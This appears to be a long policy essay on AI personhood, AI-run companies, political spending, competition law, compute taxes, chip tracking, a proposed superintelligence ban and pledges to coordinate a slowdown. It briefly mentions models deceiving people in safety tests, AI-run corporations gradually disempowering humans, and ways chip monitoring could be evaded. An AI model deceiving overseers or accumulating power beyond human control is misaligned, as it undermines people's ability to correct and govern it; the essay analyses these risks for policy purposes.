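In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) name two dangers that AI development should avoid: creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. A law meant to prevent one could cause the other. If AI systems become conscious, or have interests that people can harm, they would have a moral claim to some protection. A legislature that rules out legal personhood for AI systems, as four US states have done, might deny them that protection before anyone knows whether they need it, and the systems could not vote to change the law.

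AI companies disagree about whether current systems could be conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, says there is no evidence that they are, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). If consciousness began to emerge in training, he would want everyone to stop developing AI until they could design systems without it. Anthropic treats the consciousness of its model Claude as an open question, and has argued that Claude shows signs of introspection and internal states that mirror joy or satisfaction. Suleyman objects that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that encourages it to explore such ideas, and that Claude then writes about its "inner life" for millions of users. If so, Claude's descriptions of itself are weak evidence that it is conscious, just as denials from a model trained to deny having feelings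 would be equally weak evidence that it is not.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that legal personhood for leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, whose chairman also opposes rights for AI. Hoel and Aguirre hold that human-like rights require a consciousness that can ground personhood, and that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. Even if these networks were conscious, they argue, their consciousness would be the wrong kind to ground personhood, partly because leading systems increasingly work in swarms.

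In *Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines AI persons who deserve the same rights as humans but can divide and merge at will. If each person could give a politician up to $1,000, an AI that split into 10,000 persons could give $10 million and then merge again. A right that depends on counting persons, such as a vote, would be even easier to exploit.

Hoel and Aguirre's argument about consciousness mainly concerns current systems, so it supports withholding human-like rights now but not ruling them out permanently. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) says it would be wrong to exclude AI merely because it runs on silicon. He would rather avoid the problem by building AI that isn't conscious, which *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness* presents as a moral duty. *Anima, Bicameral* gives reasons to doubt that his methods would work.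 One method is to remove structures from a model that resemble those some scientists associate with human consciousness, but Claude can't reason over several steps without one such structure. A developer who removed it would fall behind competitors who didn't.

The objection from moral status is weaker against laws that deny AI systems personhood, because a legislature could forbid people to make an AI system suffer without letting it own property. Most countries don't treat animals as legal persons, yet many ban cruelty to them. If protecting AI systems from suffering later proved unnecessary, people would have lost little, whereas property rights would be hard to withdraw from AI systems that had grown rich. Salib and Goldstein find that bare protections don't reliably prevent conflict, but that isn't a reason to refuse them when the grounds for granting them are moral.

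But AI systems may not get even this much protection. Salib and Goldstein point out that people allow industrial-scale cruelty to animals in factory farms, where kindness would cost them money. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

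### Companies without people

Even if the public opposes AI rights, AI systems might gain legal powers through companies. A company is already a legal person, although nobody thinks it is conscious. If an AI system could control one without human owners or directors, it could use the company to own property, hire staff, go to court and, in the United States, spend money on elections. Hoel and Aguirre cite this possibility, along with the danger of losing control of AI, in arguing against giving AI systems the legal status of companies.

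A machine corporation could accumulate wealth for a very long time. Human shareholders usually want to spend some of their profits, but a company that nobody owned could reinvest all of its profits. If it started with $10 million and earned 10% a year, it would have about $1.2 billion after 50 years, whereas an otherwise identical company that paid out half its profits would have about $115 million. Human employees and suppliers would come to depend on the machine corporation and might defend it politically. This could produce gradual disempowerment without any AI system breaking the law.

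This danger is greatest if no human can claim the company's profits or replace its AI. Delaware's draft is much more modest because it would require every AI-run company to have an owner who could dissolve it. Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations include control by natural persons, registration, and decisions that people can read. These measures would restrict how companies use AI without settling whether AI systems deserve protection for their own sake.

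According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), people could still shut AI down if it had rights. The paper argues that courts could balance an AI's rights against human safety, as they already balance people's rights against one another, and that a shutdown procedure could be at least as safe and feasible as it would be if AI had no rights. States can dissolve companies, even though companies are legal persons. An emergency order could take effect at once, with a hearing afterwards.

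That is a good answer to the fear that a judge would have to let a dangerous AI keep running. It is less reassuring about a machine corporation that obeys the law while it grows. A court would have no obvious reason to dissolve the corporation after ten years, and after forty, thousands of workers and customers might testify on its behalf.

### Who gains from keeping AI out of a profession?

Limits on the use of AI can also hurt consumers. Suppose five million households each pay a tax adviser $200 a year, and an AI service could do the same work for $20. A rule that only licensed advisers may prepare tax returns would cost each household $180 a year and protect an average of $20,000 in fees for each of 50,000 advisers. As Olson's theory predicts, each adviser would have much more reason to lobby than each household would.

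The rule might still be worth having. Households would be better off with it if the AI service's mistakes cost customers an average of $200 more than an adviser's, but worse off if they cost only $5 more. Advisers would have just as much reason to defend the rule in either case, so their lobbying is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central government regulator would be a poor choice on both practical and political-economy grounds. One danger is that professions and industries threatened by AI could capture the regulator. Doctors, broadcasters and banks already have lobbyists, and a single agency would give them one place to seek delays and exemptions. Officials might also be too cautious, because approving a harmful AI service would risk a scandal, while patients who never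 received a useful one might not know what they had missed.

Ball proposes instead that private bodies certify AI developers under government supervision. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users misusing their models. Several certifying bodies would compete, so no single set of officials or professions could decide every rule.

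Ball also warns that rules written for the largest models can end up covering small firms. Many firms may be able to afford a model in a few years that needs an enormous budget today, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover more of them. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half of revenue for one with sales of $10 million. Ball thinks it is better to regulate leading AI companies as a whole than individual models.

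But private certifiers could be captured too. Developers would have reason to choose a lenient one, as banks could shop around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government would have to authorise every certifier. Still, the protection from lawsuits would leave some victims of misuse unable to recover money from the developer. AI companies could also become the new incumbents and defend certification rules that smaller competitors couldn't meet.

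Ball accepts that free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of new technology, so he does not oppose all restrictions. A regulator could reduce the risk of protectionism by setting the same standard for people and machines. In the tax example, it could make every service repay any penalties its mistakes cause. The advisers could then keep their customers only by making fewer mistakes or offering something else people value.

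### Who would keep the strongest systems?

Restrictions on AI often apply to some users and not others. A government might keep a powerful model from the public but let its own intelligence agencies use it, and a developer barred from selling the model might still use it for research. If the model gives these exempt users a large economic or military advantage, everyone else would find it harder to compete with them or notice what they were doing.

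A mild example of unequal access occurred in June 2026, when more than a hundred American companies and agencies regained access to Anthropic's Mythos model several days before the public regained access to Fable. Officials had a reason for this, since cybersecurity teams needed Mythos to defend their systems. But a similar arrangement lasting years could give the chosen companies a permanent advantage.

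Ball notes that one can doubt whether any set of actors should have absolute control over the development of something as powerful as AI. That doubt applies to governments as much as to companies. If a state's officials were the only people with advanced AI, the state could more easily stop depending on its people, and Kulveit and colleagues see that dependence as a protection.

Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, consider a more unusual remedy, which is to give AI agents rights as a counterweight to corporate power over them. Their "devolution argument" does not assume that the agents are conscious. For example, if an agent had a legal right to refuse to spy on its user, the company that built it could not simply order it to spy. But companies run the most advanced systems on their own servers and decide how to train them. *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness* argues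 that freedom for such an AI would be largely an illusion. A company could train its agent never to use the right to refuse.

Power can also become concentrated if governments do nothing. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how a few companies gain power by controlling computing, data, models and the services through which people use them. Workers, smaller firms and governments may then find it hard to stop using those companies. The paper argues that people need a practical way to challenge or replace a supplier, and that having a rival product on the market may not be enough to give them one. It doesn't claim that large technology companies inevitably violate people's rights. The European Union already has laws on competition, data protection and digital markets that could help.

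The danger of concentration is therefore a reason to choose restrictions carefully. A ban on public use with a broad government exemption would increase concentration, while a rule that stopped one company from controlling most of the chips, or made it easier for customers to switch suppliers, would reduce it. Small companies might still be unable to afford the most advanced systems, but they could buy access from more than one supplier.

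### Which limits do these objections affect?

The table shows how far each objection counts against five possible restrictions.

| Restriction | Conflict with AI | Wrongs to AI | Protection of incumbents | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computation for training new systems | Weak | Weak | Moderate, if small firms can't comply | Strong, if some developers are exempt |
| Limits on using AI in licensed professions | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate, if large institutions are exempt |
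| Ban on AI systems owning property | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Human control of every company | Moderate, if AI has its own goals | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Cap on political spending by all companies | None | None | Weak | None |

These ratings are rough judgements and depend on the details. For example, a ban on AI systems owning property would be more dangerous if they had no other way to benefit from cooperation, such as earning computing time. The case for trade applies to AI systems that already exist and have goals of their own. Salib and Goldstein say that forbidding people to create dangerous systems might be wise if it were feasible, so their argument gives little reason to oppose a cap on training.

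Salib and Goldstein think political rights for AI are probably unnecessary, because trade requires contracts and property, not votes or campaign donations. Super PACs such as Leading the Future, and the networks that oppose it, spend money from human donors and from companies that people run. Limiting their spending would raise hard questions about free speech, but it would not take anything from an AI system. A limit on AI companies alone would help their rivals in other industries, so a cap on all companies would be fairer.

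## Which rules would limit their economic and political power?

Legislatures could limit AI-based groups by capping political spending or by regulating who may own property, how large a company may grow or who may buy chips. Each rule would apply to some groups but not others, and a few will no longer work if governments wait too long to adopt them.

### A human who answers for every AI system

A human-control rule would require every AI system that owned property or made contracts to have a named controller, either a person or an ordinary company, who could stop it and would pay for any harm it caused. A public register would list each system with its controller. Banks could check the register before opening an account, and courts could refuse to enforce an unregistered system's contracts, so officials would not have to find every hidden system. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose legal personhood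 for AI, recommend something similar.

The rule would apply to organisations that AI systems run for human owners, and it would constrain an AI with its own goals if one ever tried to hold money. It would barely affect chip makers or model developers, which people already control. A single state can adopt the rule for the companies it charters, and can require a guarantee from out-of-state companies that want to do business there.

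The simplest evasion is to name a controller who has no real control over the company. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year and answers for 4,000 AI-run companies can give each of them 30 minutes a year. India already limits a person to 20 company directorships, and a legislature could similarly limit how many AI-run companies one person may answer for. The entries in a register of controllers also need checking. Britain has required companies to name the people who control them since 2016, but it began to require proof of their identity only in November 2025. The United States passed a law in 2021 to make most small companies report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the country.

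A harder problem is that AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create. In an abstract that appears in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this lets owners split one business into many companies with little money in each. Suppose an owner puts $3 million into an AI-run repair business, and one botched repair causes $2 million of damage. The victim can recover the full $2 million if the business is a single company. But if the owner has split it into 100 companies with $30,000 each, the victim gets only $30,000, and the owner can close that company and keep running the other 99.

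A minimum capital requirement offers limited protection. If each company had to hold $50,000, the owner could split the $3 million among only 60 companies, but the victim would still get just $50,000. A $2 million minimum would protect the victim but would also keep out small businesses. Zucca proposes combining the liability of all companies under common control, so that the victim could claim against the whole $3 million.

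That remedy fails if the fault lies in the AI model that all the companies use. If the same defect caused $2 million of damage at each of the 100 companies, the victims would have $200 million in claims, and the owner would have $3 million to pay them. Zucca concludes that the model's developer should be liable for harm from the model's defects and should hold capital to pay for that harm. Developers would take efficient care only if they had to bear nearly all of the loss that the model's users can't pay. If nobody can observe a developer's safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm.

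Zucca compares this with the rule that banks must keep at least 5% of the risk when they bundle loans and sell them to investors. He also warns against copying insurance regulation, where a common standard requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200. A defect with a one in 500 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm would cost the public $100 million a year on average. But it is too unlikely to affect the required capital, so the developer would gain nothing under that standard by fixing it.

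These results come from an economic model, and the size of the effect would depend on how often AI-run companies cause harm, which nobody knows yet. But the argument exposes a gap in any rule that only requires a responsible human, because that person can be easy to identify and still be unable to pay.

### Money in elections

The Tillman Act of 1907 banned corporations from giving money to candidates for federal office. Congress passed it after investigators found that large insurance companies had secretly helped fund Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign. For decades no agency enforced the law properly, and some companies evaded it by paying bonuses that their executives then donated. Congress created the Federal Election Commission in 1974, after the Watergate investigations exposed many illegal corporate gifts.

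The ban on direct gifts still stands. But in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that corporations may spend unlimited amounts on their own election advertising. The majority held that the government may limit such spending only to prevent corruption, and that spending without a candidate's cooperation does not corrupt. An appeals court soon applied the same reasoning to groups that collect money for independent spending, which made super PACs possible.

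A cap on all companies' political spending would therefore need either a Court with different views or a constitutional amendment, which requires approval by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and by 38 states. Even then, the cap would leave out much of the AI money in the 2026 elections. Greg Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future as individuals, and the Court has protected individuals' independent spending since 1976.

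Disclosure rules are on much firmer legal ground, since eight of the nine justices upheld them in *Citizens United*. The main loophole is that nonprofits can pass money on without naming their donors, as both AI networks did in 2026. In 2022, Arizona voters closed this loophole for their state's elections by requiring large campaign spenders to name the original source of major donations. Bills to do the same nationally have repeatedly failed in the Senate.

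Federal law also bars government contractors from contributing to candidates, parties or super PACs. The ban already covers an AI company that holds a Pentagon contract, but not its executives or investors. Cities can help other people compete with rich donors instead of limiting what the rich give. Seattle, for example, has sent residents $100 in vouchers to give to local candidates.

AI-run companies may be easier to restrict than existing ones, because legislatures have not yet decided what powers to give them. Delaware could bar such companies from election spending in its draft, but this would barely restrict an owner, who could still spend from another account. No court has ruled on whose freedom of speech a ban would infringe if a company had no human members, and the question would be hard to answer because the U.S. Supreme Court defended corporate speech partly as the speech of the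 citizens who make up a corporation.

Spending limits will also matter less if AI makes persuasion cheap. $1 million buys 5,000 articles at $200 each, but ten million at ten cents each. Barnett mentions a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit the company's critics. A limit low enough to prevent that would also silence small campaign groups, so requiring disclosure of who paid for the site is probably better. Spending limits also might not change which laws pass, since money only weakly predicted which side won in Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying.

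### Who wrote the letter?

Officials also hear from the public through comments on proposed rules, and AI can write those in bulk. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in southern California, voted 7–5 against rules meant to phase out gas-powered appliances. The agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, an unusually high number, its spokesperson told Canary Media.

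The comments came through CiviClick, a Washington, DC, company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that when the agency contacted a sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not written to it or knew nothing of the message. Campaigners have asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas infrastructure in North Carolina.

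No one can know whether the emails swayed the board, as Planning Magazine says they did. Two members would have had to switch sides to reverse the vote, and they may have had other reasons to oppose the rules. Three denials also don't show how many of the 20,000 comments were forged. Many could have come from real people who clicked a button to send a letter that software had written.

Fake comments do not require modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal about internet regulation were fake. The broadband industry had paid for millions of them, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million. AI can word each comment differently, and 20,000 differently worded comments are harder to recognise as one campaign.

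An agency can test for forgery at fairly low cost by asking a random sample of people whether they sent the comments filed under their names. If 5% of comments are forged, checking 60 people gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery, provided that everyone answers. The agency could then check more, or ignore everything from the same sender. It can do this without anyone else's agreement, and the check works against any industry that hires such a service. The South Coast comments, for example, served opponents of a rule on gas appliances, not an AI-based group.

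Requiring stricter proof of identity, such as a passport, would deter people who fear their employer or have no documents, and it would not catch a real person who lends their name to an AI-written letter. Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots that try to influence votes in elections, but the ban does not cover votes by a regulatory board. Officials could also discourage bulk comments by giving less weight to the number of comments and more to the evidence in them.

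### Competition law

Competition law applies directly to the largest AI companies. A government can block a merger, forbid a company to favour its own products, or break the company up. In 1911, 41 years after Standard Oil was founded, the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 companies. A government can therefore act against a company even when much of the economy already depends on it.

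Breaking up a company reduces its political power less than its market power. The 34 oil companies still wanted low taxes on oil. Olson's theory suggests that they would find it harder to lobby together than one company would alone, but 34 large firms are still far easier to organise than their customers. The legal process is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, and almost five years later a judge declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI had brought new competitors into the market.

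Another option is to separate model developers from the businesses that use their models. A developer that sells AI to accountants and also runs its own accounting service can give that service the newest model first and may learn from its customers how their business works. A separation rule would let the developer sell the model but not compete with the buyers.

Railways that owned coal mines could carry their own coal on better terms than coal from rival mines, so in 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act, which forbade railways to transport most goods they had produced. Three years later, the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it merely owned shares. Later rulings narrowed this loophole. An AI developer could try to get around a similar rule by taking stakes in accounting firms or signing exclusive contracts with them, so a workable rule would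 have to cover both.

Separation would keep one company from spreading into every industry, but the accountants would still depend on the developer's model and might lobby alongside the developer. Separation would also give up some benefits, since a developer that runs its own service may find and fix faults faster.

Competition law can also hinder people who want to bargain with AI companies. Employees can legally form unions, but if thousands of freelance translators agree on the minimum payment they will accept for the use of their work, the law may treat this as price-fixing. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that competition authorities create "safe harbours", written assurances that such joint bargaining is legal.

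Vincent and colleagues argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever can gather and process the most of it. They want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool the rights to their data in organisations that negotiate for them. These organisations could demand payment, regular reports or limits on what an AI company does with the data. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone can do this, partly because AI companies have so much political influence and partly because countries find it hard to coordinate their rules.

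Joint bargaining could stop AI companies from settling with their opponents one at a time, but only if members can't leave the group for a better offer. There is also a limit to what an AI company will pay for. Australia passed a law in 2021 to make Google and Meta bargain with news publishers, and the regulator's former head estimated that the resulting deals were worth more than A$200 million a year. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. In Canada, it responded to a similar law by blocking news.

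The publishers' income also came to depend on the companies they were bargaining with. Writers who receive a share of AI revenue would have the same reason as Universal to want AI companies to grow. Collective bargaining may therefore spread the gains from AI more widely without reducing the number of people who defend AI.

### Taxes on AI income or compute

A tax on revenue from AI can slow the growth of AI-based groups and fund protections against them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax, partly to redistribute money and partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors. For example, it could pay a hospital to keep enough radiologists to manage without its AI software. The radiologists would then form an interest group that supports the tax.

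In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue companies earn from the use of AI models. On $100 billion of annual revenue, the tax would raise $3 billion, less than 0.1% of the more than $5 trillion the US federal government collects each year. That would not be enough to replace the taxes lost if many workers were displaced, or to restrain a fast-growing industry.

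A progressive tax could charge the largest companies higher rates. Suppose the first $1 billion of AI revenue is exempt, the next $9 billion is taxed at 5%, and everything above that at 20%. A company with revenue of $50 billion would owe $8.45 billion. If it split into five companies with $10 billion each, they would owe $2.25 billion in total. A government that wanted smaller AI companies might welcome a real split. But if the same people still controlled all five, the government would lose $6.2 billion in tax without getting one. A progressive tax therefore needs the same rule about common control that Zucca recommends for liability.

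Taxing compute avoids arguments about which revenue comes from AI. A bank that uses AI to approve loans doesn't record how much of its income the AI earned, but the operator of the chips knows how many hours they ran. However, a compute tax treats a university's cancer research the same way as an advertising company's chatbot. It also rewards companies for moving their data centres abroad or finding more efficient algorithms.

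Any government with a large market can tax AI sales to its own residents, but it may need other governments to tolerate the tax. Canada passed a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that keeps such a tax may come to depend on the revenue.

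### Chips and data centres

Advanced AI needs physical equipment that few companies can make, so governments can count it. Barnett recommends that they start by locating existing AI chips, at home and abroad, and by enforcing export controls more strictly against smuggling. Future chips could report their location. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres. Barnett wants the location mechanism to be tamper-resistant and always on, since an owner could otherwise switch it off before moving the chip.

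He also wants chip production to stay concentrated. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they rely on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Governments could allow exports of this equipment only to countries that seem likely to accept inspection later. Tracking new chips at the factory is much easier than finding chips that dealers have already sold.

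The third step is to develop ways of monitoring chips in large data centres, so that inspectors could tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Such methods exist mostly as prototypes, and they would have to withstand attacks by governments. If no one trusted these methods, the fallback would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they were off, which would also deprive people of the AI services they already use.

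If 1% of ten million chips went missing, those 100,000 chips would be enough to train a leading model, by Barnett's figures. In December 2025, American prosecutors said that a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored sites, or asking internet providers to look for the heavy data traffic that such training would create.

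These measures apply to every kind of AI-based group, including AI systems with their own goals, because all of them need chips. But they conflict with the aims of competition law. Barnett would limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also make thousands of small companies dependent on the few that own the data centres. A government that did this would need to regulate the owners' prices and forbid them from unfairly refusing customers, as many governments do with electricity networks.

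Some of these ideas have reached Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bipartisan bill on exports of AI technology, went to the Senate Banking Committee in April 2026 (LegiScan, 2026). A blunter bill, which Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The halt would slow the whole industry, treating data centres that store hospital records the same as those that train dangerous models.

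### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders went further on September 23, when he and Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work on an advanced system and get its approval before releasing the system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

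The ban depends on defining superintelligence, which is difficult. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might have decided that this included models already on sale. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the September version covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. This is narrower, but developers and officials could still argue for years about what "most domains" means.

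The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, or "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Some existing models have deceived people in safety tests, so the bill, read strictly, might ban products that millions of people use. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs.

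*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the department had its rules and reviews in place. Researchers estimate that GPT-4 passed that level in 2023. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the department could adjust its threshold as technology advances. If it kept lowering the threshold, the law would cover smaller and smaller firms, which is one of Ball's objections to such rules.

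The department could inspect developers' data centres and computer systems, and order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation and forfeit property, and some individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Others could be banned from working in the industry for ten years.

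Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. President Trump, who is firmly opposed, told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

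Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A Democratic majority may give them a hearing, but Wilkins notes that it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support them. Landes adds that voters who limited data centres were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, so they may not want to ban superintelligence.

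If the bill passed, it would restrict developers far more than any other rule described here, but it would do little about an AI-run shop or a super PAC. A company could avoid it by training models in another country, which is why the bill also directs the department to seek international agreements. Some people in the industry object to any compulsory pause without such an agreement. The power to license or destroy any advanced model would also be valuable to whoever controlled the government. A president could use it to reward friendly companies, unless courts could review the department's decisions quickly.

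The closest precedent is nuclear power. Congress gave the government a monopoly over nuclear materials in 1946, before any private nuclear industry existed, so no investors or customers stood to lose anything. In 1954 it allowed companies to build reactors under licence. The new bill, by contrast, would have to impose a pause on companies that already serve more than a billion people.

### Giving people more influence

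Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be temporary, so they also look for ways to make people more influential, beginning with measurement. They would add AI's share of output to economic statistics, which divide income between labour and capital. Statisticians could also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of new laws, since citizens can hardly influence laws that they can't understand without an AI's help.

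Such figures would make a gradual loss of influence easier to see and to trace to a cause. This is the easiest proposal in the section to adopt, because a national statistics office could start collecting the figures next year without asking anybody to give up money or power. But nobody knows what level of any measure should cause alarm, and a government could ignore the figures.

Their other proposals would change how people take part in decisions. Governments could make democratic procedures faster and more representative, and could require AI systems used in law or science to produce results people can understand. Forecasting tools might warn citizens about a policy's effects before it became hard to reverse. Each person might also have an AI delegate that argues faithfully for their interests.

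A delegate could ease part of Olson's problem. Few households would spend a weekend reading a bill that might cost them $100, but a delegate could read every bill for pennies and tell its user which ones mattered. People would still be tempted to leave the campaigning to others. Delegates might also work against one another, as agents serving separate users did in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, and most people would have to get theirs from the companies they might want to restrain. Kulveit and colleagues stress that more direct control is not always enough, because a direct democracy would be more vulnerable if AI changed its citizens' opinions in harmful ways. They admit that nobody has a convincing picture of how people would keep their influence alongside very capable AI.

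### Who has to agree, and by when?

Rules that one government can adopt alone can usually wait, but there are exceptions. For example, a single state can require human control of AI-run companies, but it would do better to act early. Chip tracking requires several countries to take part, and it becomes less useful with every chip that goes missing. The table compares the four types of rule, excluding treaties and pledges between rivals.

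| Rule | How many must cooperate | Can it wait until AI is widely deployed? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and registration | One state for its own companies; more states make evasion harder | Preferably not, because owners and staff will defend existing AI-run companies |
| Limits on political activity | One agency to check comments; one legislature for disclosure; Congress and 38 states for an amendment to cap corporate spending | Yes, though the companies will have more money to oppose it |
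| Competition law and taxes | One government with a large market; trading partners may retaliate against taxes | Yes, but a government that relies on the tax may become reluctant to restrict AI |
| Chip tracking and licensing | The few countries that make chips and chip-making equipment; at least the United States and China for a lasting limit on training | No, because chips scatter and nobody can recall a published model |

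## How can rivals agree on limits and keep to them?

A lasting limit on AI training would need the consent of competing companies and governments. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Their statement didn't call for a pause. According to The Decoder, it said that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate don't exist yet.

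What would help depends on why the parties fail to agree. If they want limits but distrust each other, they can make promises that take effect only when enough others sign. If each would rather cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma, they need inspections and penalties. Payments can win over those who would lose from a limit, and a mediator can help those who disagree only about the terms.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

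A conditional pledge binds a party only once a stated number of others have made the same promise. Suppose ten AI firms are considering a pact to slow down. If it takes effect, each signer gets a payoff of 4 and each outsider gets 6, because outsiders benefit from the added safety and also win customers. Without a pact, every firm gets 0.

If the pact needs all ten signatures, a firm never does worse by signing than by refusing. If the other nine sign, it gets 4 by signing and 0 by refusing. If any of them refuses, it gets 0 either way. But every firm also has a veto, so one that would lose from the pact can block it, and one that would gain can still demand a payment for its signature.

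On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's June pledge applied only if every rival did the same, which made it "a pledge that never has to be kept". It is true that any one rival could keep the pledge from taking effect by refusing to join. However, with an unconditional pledge, Anthropic might have lost customers without slowing anyone else.

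If the pact needs only eight signatures, a firm's best choice depends on how many of the other nine sign.

| Other firms that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 4 | 6 |

A pact that takes effect will have exactly eight signers. None of them will leave, because the pact would then collapse and the firm that left would see its payoff fall from 4 to 0. The two outsiders won't join, because each one's payoff would fall from 6 to 4. No single firm can veto this pact, but two free ride on it.

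Every firm would like to be one of those two. Suppose the firms decide separately and each signs with the same probability. When that probability is about 84%, a firm does equally well on average whether it signs or refuses. The pact then fails about 22% of the time, although all ten firms would be better off with it. The example also assumes that eight firms can provide the same safety as ten, which would be false if a single outsider could build a catastrophically dangerous system.

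The economist Alex Tabarrok (1998) proposed a way to save pacts that would fail because everyone expects them to. In his dominant assurance contract, a sponsor promises to pay everyone who signed if too few others sign. Suppose the sponsor offers each signer 1 if the ten-signature pact fails. A firm that signs then gets 4 if the other nine sign and 1 if they don't, while a firm that doesn't sign gets 0 either way. Signing is always better, so all ten sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

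With a threshold of eight, the sponsor's offer prevents failure but not free riding, since a firm that expects eight others to sign still prefers to stay out. The ten-signature version is also open to sabotage. A chip maker that feared lower sales could pay one firm slightly more than 4 to refuse, and the sponsor would then owe the other nine firms 1 each. Governments making a pact might struggle to find a sponsor that was rich enough and that they all trusted.

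### The Montreal Protocol and penalties for outsiders

A penalty can remove the temptation to stay out. If the eight signers could reduce an outsider's payoff from 6 to 3, the remaining two firms would do better to join and get 4.

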